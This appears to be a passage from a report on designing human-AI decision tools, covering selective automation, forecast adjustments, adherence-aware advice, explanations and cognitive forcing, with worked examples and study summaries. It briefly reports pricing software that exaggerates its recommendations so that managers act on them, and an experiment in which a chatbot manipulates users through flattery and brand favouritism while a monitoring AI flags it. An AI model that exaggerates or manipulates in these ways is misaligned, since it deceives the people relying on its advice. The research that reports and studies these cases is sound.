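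That result depends on the manager leaving the forecast alone on ordinary days. If the manager also moved it by 20 items on those days, the loss would be 8 francs a day, more than the loss from full automation with the smaller event. The figures for selective automation are also optimistic, because they assume that someone tells the tool which days are event days.

### Automating the confident cases

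Selective automation is easier when the tool's own output separates easy cases from hard ones. Agarwal and colleagues tested this in their fact-checking experiment, in which people recruited online judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements given a 70% probability were true.

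If the AI's calibrated probability is $x$, following it gives the right answer with probability $\max(x, 1-x)$. Let $V(x)$ be the share of statements that people classify correctly after seeing $x$. To maximise accuracy, a firm should automate a case when

$$\max(x, 1-x) > V(x).$$

A rational person would never fall below the left-hand side, because they could always just follow the AI. In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each, and they did fall below it when the AI was confident:

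| AI's probability that the statement is true | People's estimated accuracy after seeing it | Accuracy of following the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

The two accuracies were equal at about 33% and 69%. The best policy was therefore to automate statements outside that range and give people the rest. A second stage, with 2,000 new participants, tested policies based on these estimates:

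| Policy | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's figure | 68.9% |
| People decide everything with the AI's figure | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its figure | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its figure | 74.9% |

The best policy was 6.0 percentage points more accurate than people alone. Selective automation achieved 5.8 of those points without showing anyone the AI's figure. A figure close to 50% contains little information, so it could add little to what people already knew. Selective automation also cut the average time people spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20 when they saw the figure and 16 when they didn't.

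Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that an ideal combination of each person's answer and the AI's figure would be 75.3% accurate, so a more elaborate way of combining them would have gained almost nothing here. The fact-checkers were amateurs, and professionals with better information might add more.

Better AI can reduce the share of cases worth giving to people. In August 2026 Agarwal and colleagues updated their estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, which classified 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements correctly on its own. The best policy would still give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. Requiring people to make every decision would lower accuracy to 83.0%. These projections assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. Sol's true accuracy is probably higher than measured,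 because wrong or ambiguous labels in the database accounted for 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers checked.

The rule gives all errors equal weight. A lender that loses more from making a bad loan than from rejecting a good one would have to compare expected costs instead of accuracy. An ordering or pricing tool also needs some equivalent of the AI's probability, since a recommended price isn't simply right or wrong. Zalando's prediction of which overrides would do well is one such equivalent.

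### Hotel prices and the cost of paying attention

Automation can be worth more than its accuracy alone suggests when decisions are frequent and each takes effort. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studied nine hotels that received price recommendations from an independent software company. Managers changed the price for a given room and arrival date about once a month, while the recommendation changed about four times as often. They could accept recommendations with one click, but to set a different price they had to open other screens and type it in.

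Even a small cost of this kind can leave many prices unchanged. Suppose that a price €$m$ away from the best one loses $0.05m^2$ euros, and that dealing with it takes €5 worth of the manager's time. The manager should act only when

$$0.05m^2 > 5, \quad \text{or} \quad m > 10.$$

The threshold is proportional to the square root of the cost, so cutting the cost a hundredfold, to 5 cents, would lower the threshold only tenfold, to €1.

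The software company attracts customers by showing how much revenue hotels gain, and the manager's time costs it nothing, so it has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the price is €100 and the best price is €108. If the software honestly recommended €108, the manager would see a loss of €3.20 and ignore the recommendation, because responding would take €5 worth of time. If it recommended €112, the loss would appear to be €7.20, and a manager who believed this would accept. The price would then be €4 too high instead of €8 too low, so the hotel would gain €2.40 in revenue but use €5 worth of the manager's time. An automated system could set the price at €108 and avoid losing either revenue or time.

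Garcia and colleagues estimate that the recommendations exaggerated price changes by a factor of 1.2, so a justified rise of €10 became a recommended rise of €12. Managers appeared to allow for this when they set prices themselves, changing them by 0.72% on average for each 1% change in the recommendation. But they copied the recommendation in 84% of price changes, and in 95% when it had moved by more than a tenth of the current price, so they used their own judgement least often on the largest changes.

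According to the researchers' model, the existing arrangement reduced losses from wrong prices by only 1% to 2% compared with never changing prices at all. Full automation would have reduced them by 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of the extra gain would have come from changing prices more often, and the rest equally from removing the exaggeration and from processing information without effort.

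These are simulations from a model fitted to company records, and none of the hotels switched to automation for the study. The estimate of the exaggeration comes from managers' behaviour, so it depends on the model's assumptions about how they think. The model does account for the loss from ignoring managers' private information, which could be very precise but which they rarely used. Some pricing companies offer an intermediate arrangement, in which the algorithm changes prices within an agreed range and a person approves anything outside it.

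Keeping a person in control is not always expensive. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a study by Bianchi and Brière of a tool that contacts investors when their portfolios have moved too far from their targets. Investors who used it rebalanced more often and earned higher returns, and leaving the final decision to them cost very little compared with full automation. The introduction also describes a field experiment by Yang and colleagues in which involving a human adviser made clients more willing to take AI-based investment advice but didn't improve the advice.

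### Adjusting the forecast instead of the order

A firm can use people's useful information without leaving the whole decision to them. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a field experiment at an American chain of car-parts stores. The chain's buyers could change the demand forecasts for some products before an algorithm calculated how much to stock, while other products were fully automated. Allowing adjustments raised profit by 4.92% on average.

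In Kesavan and Kushwaha's earlier experiment, by contrast, overriding the tool's output reduced profitability. The two results come from separate experiments, so the difference doesn't measure the benefit of having people adjust the tool's inputs instead of its outputs. But the newsvendor example suggests why there could be a benefit. Without a tool, the manager who knew that demand would be 40 higher would have ordered 217, which is further from the best order of 265 than the 225 the tool recommended without that information. If the manager had added 40 to the forecast, the tool would have accounted for the profit margin and produced the right order.

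Adjusting an input can still do harm. Let the tool's forecast error be $\varepsilon$ and the person's adjustment be $\eta$. The variance of the new error is

$$\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon + \eta) = \operatorname{var}(\varepsilon) + \operatorname{var}(\eta) + 2\operatorname{cov}(\varepsilon, \eta).$$

The adjustment reduces the variance only if $\operatorname{cov}(\varepsilon, \eta) < -\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{var}(\eta)$, which means that adjustments have to offset the tool's errors reliably enough to make up for the noise they add.

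A buyer with real information can make forecasts worse by adjusting them too much. Suppose a tool's forecast is always 10 units too high or 10 too low, equally often, and a buyer moves each forecast by 10. The error disappears when the buyer moves the forecast in the right direction and otherwise doubles to 20. If the buyer is right 70% of the time, the average squared error rises from 100 to 120. Adjustments of this size improve the forecasts only if the buyer is right more than 75% of the time. If the same buyer, still right 70% of the time, moved each forecast by only 5, the average squared error would fall to 85.

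The car-parts buyers passed this test. In their web appendix, Kesavan and colleagues report that the adjustments added 2,361 to the variance of the forecast errors but removed 4,130, a net reduction of 1,768.

The tenth of products with the highest gross margin (the margin on each unit multiplied by the number sold) accounted for 66% of the total profit gain from adjustments, and the top fifth accounted for 97%. Adjustments reduced profit on products between the 20th and 40th percentiles. Buyers may have thought harder about products that earned more, but among established products they changed forecasts for low-margin items almost as often as for high-margin ones (79% of items compared with 82%).

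Kesavan and colleagues' figures imply that the total gain would have been about a tenth larger if the firm had automated the four groups where automation did better. That probably overstates the benefit, because those groups were chosen after the results were known. Automating low-margin products would also save buyers' time, which the figures don't include.

### Asking what the tool has missed

A firm that wants to use people's private information can ask them to forecast demand or to say how much the tool's forecast should change because of information the tool lacks. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong prove that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions when people's judgements contain random error.

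A person asked to forecast demand has to work through the sales history as well as the private information, and makes errors along the way. The manager in the previous section forecast 75 after subtracting a cancelled order of 30 units from an estimate of 105. If the firm compares 75 with the tool's 100, it will infer that the private information lowers demand by 25 units, but if it asks the manager for the adjustment directly, it will get the correct figure of 30.

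In general, let $s$ be the true effect of the private information. If the tool reads the sales history perfectly, the firm observes

$$\text{fresh forecast} - \text{tool's forecast} = s + e_{\text{history}} + e_{\text{private}}$$

from the question about demand, and

$$\text{requested adjustment} = s + e_{\text{private}}$$

from the question about the adjustment. Here $e_{\text{history}}$ is the person's random error in reading the sales history, and $e_{\text{private}}$ is the error in judging the private information. The tool should use only part of a noisy answer. If $s$ has variance $S$, the noise in the answer has variance $N$, and the tool gives the answer the best possible weight of $S/(S+N)$, the remaining error has variance

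$$\frac{S \times N}{S + N}.$$

The table shows the result when the private information typically changes demand by 10 units, so $S = 100$. All the errors are independent and average zero.

| Typical error in reading the history | Typical error in judging private information | Remaining variance, fresh forecast | Remaining variance, adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 3 | 52.2 | 8.3 |
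| 10 | 30 | 90.9 | 90.0 |

The choice of question makes no difference when people read the history without random error. A manager who always starts exactly 5 units too high causes no problem either, because the firm can learn this from past forecasts and subtract the 5 units. The choice also matters little when people judge their private information badly, because then neither answer is much use. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong found support for these predictions in experiments with students and online workers.

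Asking people to adjust the tool's forecast gives them less opportunity for naive advice weighting, because they don't produce a second forecast to average with the first. But it works only if they know which inputs the tool already uses.

### Turning a manager's forecast into an order

Some managers can't separate what they know from the rest of their judgement. Blair Flicker's method, FIND (Forecast to Individualized Normative Distribution), converts an ordinary forecast into a corrected distribution of demand, which the firm can then use to calculate the best order.

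A simple version of the idea needs only a record of one manager's forecasts and what demand turned out to be. Suppose that when this manager forecasts 200, demand averages 180 with a standard deviation of 30, roughly in a bell curve. The manager's forecasts of 200 are therefore 20 too high on average. For a product whose best order is at the 75% point of the distribution, the firm should order

$$180 + 0.67 \times 30 \approx 200.$$

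For a product whose best order is at the 25% point of demand, the order should be about 160. If demand averages 195 with a standard deviation of 15 when another manager forecasts 200, the orders should be about 205 at the 75% point and 185 at the 25% point. The same forecast leads to different orders because the managers differ in bias and insight.

The manager never chooses an order, so the pull to the centre can't directly affect it. The conversion can also preserve information that the manager can't explain. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, Flicker tested the method in eight experiments, some with images or sounds as the clues to demand. The method consistently did better than both people's own orders and algorithmic benchmarks.

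The firm needs enough past forecasts from each manager to estimate the correction. The correction can also stop working if managers respond to it, for example by adding 10% to their forecasts once they notice that the firm always takes 10% off.

### Advice that people may not follow

Some decisions will stay with people, for legal reasons or because only they have the necessary information. But most tools calculate their advice as if people will follow all of it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet calculate the best advice for people who sometimes return to their old habits.

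Their model covers a series of decisions in which each action affects the situations that come later. A policy is a rule that says what to do in every situation. If $\theta$ is the person's adherence, the policy actually carried out is

$$\pi_{\text{actual}} = \theta\,\pi_{\text{advice}} + (1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{habit}}.$$

With $\theta = 0.7$, the person follows the advice with probability 0.7 at each step and otherwise does what they would have done without the tool.

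To find the best advice, let $V(s)$ be the value of being in situation $s$, given that the person will also ignore some of the later advice. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the immediate reward for action $a$ plus the expected (and possibly discounted) value of the situations it leads to. If $h(s)$ is the habitual action, then

$$V(s) = \max_a \big[\theta\,Q(s,a) + (1-\theta)\,Q(s,h(s))\big].$$

The tool can solve this equation with standard methods, working backwards from the last decision if there is one. The second term doesn't depend on the advice, so the best advice is still the action with the highest $Q$. But $Q$ now accounts for the risk that the person will return to habit at a later step.

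In the earlier case, a tool recommends a small order today because it plans a large one tomorrow, when the supplier is cheaper. The shop manager usually orders the same amount each day, which earns €6,000. The tool's plan earns €10,000 if the manager completes both steps, but the shop loses €10,000 if the manager returns to the usual amount on the second day.

Once the manager has placed the small order, the plan's expected value in thousands of euros is

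$$10\theta - 10(1-\theta) = 20\theta - 10.$$

The manager places that small order with probability $\theta$, and otherwise earns the usual 6. Advising the ambitious plan is therefore worth

$$\theta(20\theta - 10) + 6(1-\theta) = 20\theta^2 - 16\theta + 6.$$

| Adherence ($\theta$) | Value of advising the ambitious plan | Best advice | Value of the best advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 | Habit | 6.0 |
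| 0.7 | 4.6 | Habit | 6.0 |
| 0.8 | 6.0 | Either | 6.0 |
| 0.9 | 7.8 | Ambitious plan | 7.8 |
| 1.0 | 10.0 | Ambitious plan | 10.0 |

The ambitious plan is the best decision, but it is the best advice only when adherence is above 0.8. At 0.7, the shop would do better with no tool than with one that recommended the plan. If adherence rose from zero to 0.4, the shop would do worse, because the manager would start the plan more often but usually fail to finish it.

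Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show how badly occasional overrides can turn out. They also prove that advice that accounts for adherence never does worse than habit, and that its value never falls as adherence rises. The best advice changes only at certain levels of adherence, such as 0.8 here, and above the highest of these it is the same as for a person who follows everything.

Partial adherence doesn't change the best advice when decisions are separate and adherence doesn't depend on what the tool recommends. For example, a doctor who ignores a recommendation for one patient doesn't usually change the options for the next. The firm loses the value of the ignored advice but has no reason to change the rest.

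The loss from ignoring partial adherence also depends on how harmful the decision-maker's habit is. In a simulation of machine maintenance, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet found that ignoring partial adherence could reduce the return by up to 13% when the operator's habit was never to repair the machine, and by up to 4% when the habit was to repair it after a breakdown. In a simplified medical example, the largest loss was 6.5% when doctors habitually prescribed a low dose and close to zero when they habitually prescribed a high one.

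### Estimating adherence

The standard model assumes the firm knows both the person's habit and $\theta$. If it knows only a range for $\theta$, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that planning for the lowest plausible value gives the best worst-case result. A shop that believed adherence was between 0.7 and 0.95 would therefore recommend the habit. This is safe, but if adherence were 0.95, the shop would give up about €2,850.

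A tool can also learn $\theta$ as it goes. Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023), in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, update the estimate after each decision:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \frac{n\,\theta_{\text{old}} + y}{n+1},$$

where $n$ is the number of earlier decisions and $y$ is 1 if the person followed the advice and 0 if not. After seven acceptances in ten decisions, one more acceptance raises the estimate from 0.70 to 0.73. Faros and colleagues prove that a learning algorithm based on this update eventually finds the best advice, provided that the habit is known and always leads to the same action in the same situation.

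Estimating adherence precisely enough takes time when it is close to a threshold. If the true value is around 0.8, the firm needs about 256 decisions to estimate it to within 0.05 (at two standard errors). The firm can't use decisions where the advice and the habit agree, because nobody can tell which the person followed. A shop whose tool starts by recommending the habit would therefore never discover that its manager had become willing to follow the ambitious plan.

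An average can also hide how overrides are distributed. The calculation above assumes that following the first step says nothing about whether the manager will follow the second. Suppose instead that 70% of managers follow both steps and 30% follow neither. Average adherence is still 0.7, but nobody abandons the plan halfway, and advising it is worth

$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 6 = 8.8$$

instead of 4.6. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's equivalence results for random overrides don't cover linked decisions like these. Their approach still gives protection against the worst case, but it may be much too cautious. A firm should therefore check whether the people who start a plan usually finish it.

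It may also be able to link the steps itself, by asking the manager to approve the small and large orders together. If that isn't possible, the firm should concentrate on raising adherence at the second step. An increase to 0.9, with adherence at the first step still at 0.7, would raise the plan's value from 4.6 to 7.4.

The model also treats an override as a return to habit, not as a response to new information. That would poorly describe the car-parts buyers' decisions about new products, where overrides made money. A firm that used the model there might design its advice to prevent useful corrections. It should first estimate the value of the overrides, then apply the model to the kinds of decision where overrides lose money.

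### Changing the recommendation itself

When people move only part of the way towards a recommended number, the tool could overshoot to compensate. If a person's first estimate is $f$, the target is $r$ and the advice weight is $w$, the recommendation that brings them exactly to the target is

$$f + \frac{r-f}{w}.$$

For a buyer who starts at 150, has an advice weight of 0.4 and should order 225, this gives a recommendation of 337.5. The buyer knows that demand never goes above 300, so the recommendation would look absurd. Even a believable exaggeration may stop working once people notice it. Agarwal and colleagues raise this concern about exaggerating an AI's probabilities, and hotel managers already seem to give less than full weight to the prices their software recommends.

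Personal AI assistants make overshooting less reliable, because a firm may not know whether a person has asked one for a second opinion. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* proves that when the assistant disagrees with the firm's target, no single recommendation can remove the error both for people who consult the assistant and for people who don't. Its forecasting experiment tested a correction that assumed participants would average the two recommendations and ignore their own first estimates. The correction lowered the average error but didn't eliminate it. Participants actually gave their first estimates about a third of the weight.

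Another approach is to recommend a good option that people are more likely to accept. Suppose people who don't follow the advice take their habitual action, which is worth 6. Option A is worth 10 but people follow it only 30% of the time, while option B is worth 8 and people follow it 90% of the time. Recommending A is worth $0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 6 = 7.2$, and recommending B is worth $0.9 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 6 = 7.8$. The best advice here differs from the best decision, even though there is only one step, because adherence depends on the recommendation.

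Alibaba tried adjusting its advice in warehouses where software recommends a box for each order and packers can choose another. Packers sometimes switched to a larger box, perhaps because it took less effort to fill. In a field experiment by Sun and colleagues, summarised by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, the researchers changed the recommendations for orders where the packer had a more than 50% chance of rejecting the original box. This reduced non-adherence by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

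The best cut-off depends on what a rejected recommendation costs. Suppose an order costs 30 cents to pack in a small box and 40 cents in a large one, and a packer who rejects the small box wastes another 15 cents' worth of time before using the large one. If the chance of rejection is $q$, recommending the small box costs

$$30(1-q) + 55q = 30 + 25q \text{ cents}.$$

This is less than 40 cents only when $q$ is below 0.4, so the software should recommend the large box for any order with a higher chance of rejection.

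The fall in packing time is better evidence that Alibaba's change helped than the rise in adherence is. Software that always recommended the box a packer would have chosen anyway would have perfect adherence but no effect on the choice of box. However, packing time doesn't account for the cost of any extra cardboard.

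## Explanations, required reflection and other changes to what the user sees

The same recommendation can lead to different decisions depending on what else is on the screen and when it appears. At Zara, showing managers last year's figure for comparison seems to have raised adherence in franchises. Most of the designs below have the harder aim of helping people reject bad recommendations while still accepting good ones.

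### Why explanations can raise agreement with wrong advice

In experiments where people and AI systems were about equally accurate, explanations led people to accept more of the AI's suggestions, both right and wrong, according to the review of earlier work in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). An explanation should help people judge whether a recommendation is sound, but people may have accepted more suggestions because they treated the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system was competent.

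This effect can look like an improvement. Suppose a tool recommends yes or no and is right with probability $a$. If an explanation raises acceptance of right recommendations by $\Delta_r$ and of wrong ones by $\Delta_w$, accuracy changes by

$$a\,\Delta_r - (1-a)\,\Delta_w.$$

If a tool is right 80% of the time and an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept both its right and its wrong recommendations, accuracy rises by 8 − 2 = 6 points. But people are no better at spotting errors, and a message telling them to trust the tool could have had the same effect. A firm testing explanations should therefore measure acceptance separately for right and wrong recommendations.

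### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, so an explanation helps when it makes checking easier. The parts buyer whose tool was wrong once in 100 cases had no reason to spend €6 on a check that saved €4 on average. The check would be worthwhile if an explanation cut its cost to €2, but not if the explanation took as long to read as the original evidence.

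Across five experiments, 731 people had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

In the first experiment, highlighting did not detectably change how often people accepted wrong answers in small and medium mazes. It reduced acceptance in the largest mazes (50 squares by 50), which took much more effort to solve alone. A written route ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation. When the part of the route beyond the wall turned blue, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.

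These explanations always exposed the AI's errors, but real ones may not. For the bakery, a useful explanation might be: "A seventh tray of pastries would leave time for only three trays of bread, and profit would fall from £300 to £270." The baker can check this in seconds, because seven trays of pastries take 21 of the 24 quarter-hours of hand work. But it wouldn't help on a day when the school next door is closed, so the screen also needs to state that the plan assumes all six trays of pastries will sell. Showing a tool's inputs reduced prediction error in the experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, whereas the written rationale for the South Korean pension portfolios had no detectable effect.

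In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should concentrate on verifying what AI systems produce instead of explaining opaque models after the fact. Much of this verification is easy for an optimisation tool, because separate software can check a plan against the constraints and recalculate its profit. However, that software can't check whether the constraints and the objective are the right ones.

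### When an explanation ends the search too early

An explanation that is quick to read can also stop people from looking further. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) studied this with 119 people who work with machine learning. Participants answered five multiple-choice questions about a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Some had interpretability tools, either fixed charts or interactive dashboards, that showed how each input affected the model's predictions. The rest had an ordinary programming notebook and had to find or write code for any charts they wanted.

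| What participants had | Average time on the questions | Reported effort (1 to 7) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notebook | 19.7 minutes | 4.2 | 59% |
| Fixed charts (two groups) | 3.9 and 4.6 minutes | 3.3 and 3.5 | 44% and 42% |
| Interactive dashboards (two groups) | 3.3 and 4.6 minutes | 4.5 and 4.7 | 41% and 42% |

Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so guessing would have scored 40%. The groups with interpretability tools did little better than that, yet they were more confident in their answers than the group without the tools.

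Kaur and colleagues attribute the result to satisficing. One question was what the model had predicted for a particular person. A large negative bar on the chart suggested a low income, but the positive bars together outweighed it. Participants who looked no further than the negative bar got the answer wrong. The researchers had expected interactive features to encourage more careful thought, but the dashboards took more effort than the fixed charts and produced no better answers.

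The experiment can't separate the effect of the charts from the effect of the extra work. The notebook group read more documentation and wrote more code, which may have taught them about the data.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing deliberately adds this kind of work. A design might make users commit to an answer before they see the recommendation, wait for it to appear, or answer questions about it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, was an influential early test. According to a summary by Vasconcelos and colleagues, forcing made people accept fewer wrong AI suggestions but also fewer right ones, and people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

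Requiring people to reflect can lead them to reject more wrong recommendations but also more right ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the tool's accuracy. If the tool is right 80% of the time, a one-percentage-point drop in acceptance of right recommendations cancels out a four-point drop in acceptance of wrong ones. If it is right 95% of the time, the same drop cancels out a 19-point drop. Requiring reflection on every recommendation from a very accurate tool is therefore likely to do harm unless it almost never leads people to reject good advice.

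Some evidence supports asking people to commit to an answer before they see the tool's. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. People were most accurate when they made their own prediction before seeing an algorithm's. Even so, their initial prediction was more accurate than the algorithm's in 36% of cases, and in about a third of those, seeing the algorithm's prediction made them less accurate.

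More recent results are mixed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the tasks contained planted errors. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, some had to say what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

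People who looked for assumptions missed errors less often than people who answered the "what if" questions, but not significantly less often than people who had no questions. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, though, so a firm that chose between the two sets by asking users would probably pick the less effective one. A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people, puts the four groups in the opposite order of accuracy. It also reverses the difference between tasks with and without errors, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards in one of the analyses. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence for either set of questions.

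An adaptive design interrupts people only when there is a specific reason to doubt the advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested one with 150 people who used a chatbot to plan a trip and a work presentation. At set points the chatbot tried to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. A second AI system monitored the conversation and displayed a warning when it detected manipulation. The warnings reduced the share of manipulative suggestions that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%, although participants reported no greater awareness of manipulation.

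Another group had to write a reply to each warning, and its results did not differ significantly from those of people who saw no warnings. Each group had only 30 people, so this doesn't prove that writing replies cancelled the benefit of the warnings. The experiment also measured only decisions in which the chatbot was steering people, so it can't show whether warnings would also discourage people from following good advice.

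### Showing how confident the tool is

A confidence display gives users a reason to treat some recommendations differently. Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time in half of its cases and 65% of the time in the other half, and its user is right 75% of the time in both. Always following the tool gives 80% accuracy. If the user follows it only when it is confident and decides the other cases alone, accuracy rises to (95 + 75)/2 = 85%.

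To achieve this, the tool's stated confidence has to match its real accuracy, and users have to know roughly how accurate they are themselves. A user who believed they were right 97% of the time would never follow the tool, so their accuracy would stay at 75%.

In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, seeing an AI's probabilities helped the fact-checkers but did not help the radiologists on average. Both experiments compared seeing a probability with seeing nothing from the AI, so they don't show whether a probability works better than a plain recommendation.

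The meaning of confidence is also less obvious for an optimisation tool. Solvers often report an optimality gap, which is the most by which the plan they have found could fall short of the best one. In the newsvendor example, the solver can prove that 225 is the best order, so the gap is zero. But the day's result could still be anything from a loss of 675 francs to a profit of 2,025, depending on demand. A buyer could misread "0% gap" as certainty about profit, so the screen should show the range of likely profits separately from the gap.

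### Giving advice only when it is likely to help

People may start to ignore advice that appears in every case. Noti and Chen tested a system that gives advice only when it is likely to improve the decision. The user first predicts a defendant's risk of breaking the release terms. A separate model, trained on 6,250 predictions by 250 earlier participants, then estimates whether the algorithm's prediction is likely to be more accurate than the user's. The system shows the algorithm's prediction only if so.

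In the main experiment, 1,096 people recruited online assessed 50 defendants each. The score for each prediction was one minus the square of the error, which is the gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). For example, a prediction of 30% for someone who kept to the terms (outcome 0) scored 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

| When people saw the algorithm's figure | Average score | Share of differing figures they adopted exactly |
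|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 68% |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
| When the model expected it to help | 0.781 | 74% |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 72% |

The selective system showed its figure in 37% of cases. Its users scored significantly higher than people who always saw the figure, but only by 0.011. The algorithm alone scored 0.801. The last row of the table is a benchmark that uses the known outcomes, so no real system could match it, but it shows how far scores could rise if the figure were shown at better times.

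Noti and Chen also found what they call a scarcity effect. Among people who saw the figure in randomly chosen cases, those who happened to see it less often were more likely to adopt it. Scarcity alone isn't enough to improve scores, though, because the random group as a whole scored lower than people who always saw the figure.

Selective advice also preserved people's useful habit of sometimes predicting a risk of zero. Without advice, people did this in about a tenth of cases, and these predictions were more accurate than their average prediction. The algorithm never predicted zero, and people who saw its figure every time almost stopped doing so too, while users of the selective system continued.

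One drawback of selective advice is that users have to make their own prediction in every case. Another is that it changes the mix of errors. Noti and Chen counted predictions above 30% as high risk. Based on their error rates, selective advice would produce about 100 fewer false alarms per 1,000 defendants than constant advice, but would miss about 30 more people who go on to break their terms. A court that considered a missed violation more than about three times as bad as a false alarm would prefer constant advice.

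### Designing recommendations around what people already know

A recommendation that is best on average may add little where the user is already well informed. Suppose four of ten applicants are engineers, all of them good, and only two of the other six are good. An algorithm that has no data on which job each person applied for would recommend hiring all ten, because six are good. But if the manager always hires the engineers anyway, the algorithm should recommend "don't hire", because its advice affects only the other six applicants. The manager then gets eight decisions right instead of six.

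In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) tested this idea on 1,083 people in a hiring game. Participants knew which role each of 25 imaginary applicants wanted, and that all the engineers were good. The algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, one of five. Either piece of information alone was enough to make the right decision 76% of the time.

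| Recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Best for all applicants of that type | 76.2% |
| Same, but withheld for two personality types | 78.8% |
| Best for non-engineers of that type | 81.6% |
| Same, but withheld for two personality types | 80.1% |

Withholding some recommendations improved results with the ordinary algorithm by 2.6 percentage points. It made no clear difference with the algorithm designed around non-engineers, although a perfectly rational user would have done best with that combination. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the combination's complexity made people perform worse. Designing the recommendations for cases where people were unsure improved results more, by 5.4 points over the ordinary algorithm.

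These recommendations are worse than ordinary ones for anybody who follows them blindly. In the example with ten applicants, a new manager who applied "don't hire" to everyone would get only four decisions right. In the experiment, 376 of the 961 people who received recommendations failed a question about how their algorithm worked, and the benefits were clearer among those who answered every question correctly. A firm also needs to know where its staff's judgement is reliable, and a record of their unaided decisions can help to show this.

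### Highlighting facts instead of recommending an action

A tool can also leave out the recommendation and direct people's limited attention to the facts that matter most. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) model an algorithm that chooses a few facts about each case for a person to read. The person can check these facts and combine them with private information.

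Which facts a tool should highlight depends on how people interpret the selection. Suppose a lender's tool highlights an applicant's phone number when it predicts repayment and the postcode when it predicts default. A reader who knows this rule can tell the forecast from which item is highlighted, but a reader who takes each item at face value learns nothing useful. Guo and Spiess prove that highlighting designed for readers who know the rule can fail badly with readers who take the facts at face value. Such highlighting can also be computationally intractable to design. They recommend designing for readers who take the facts at face value, using a simple method that adds one informative fact at a time.

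They tested this kind of highlighting on data about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul, using a simulated reader. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each home reduced the loss from wrong estimates by more than half compared with always showing the same ten. It also did better than showing all 43 facts other than the price, because some accurate facts led the simulated reader towards a wrong conclusion. The algorithm has all the information about a case, apparently including the price, which a tool in use could only estimate. The result shows what highlighting might achieve, but no people took part, so it doesn't show how real readers respond.

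*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports a related experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Their decisions were unbiased without AI advice. When a biased algorithm recommended an action, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same advice took the form of a descriptive flag, their decisions remained unbiased. However, a flag that people can easily disregard may also have less influence when the tool is right.

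### Replacing a full plan with a short tip

Some plans are too complicated to follow step by step. Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Park Sinchaisri developed a method that learns short tips from data. Guo and Spiess describe it as targeting bottlenecks in how people make a series of decisions. The method compares what people usually do with what the best policy would do, then looks for a simple rule that would most improve the final result if people followed it. In the developers' experiments, the tips improved participants' performance at managing a virtual kitchen.

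A shop manager who tends to place a small order today and then forget the large one tomorrow could benefit from a tip such as "If you ordered little today, order a lot tomorrow." The tip addresses the step where the plan usually fails, and the manager doesn't need to understand the rest of the calculation.

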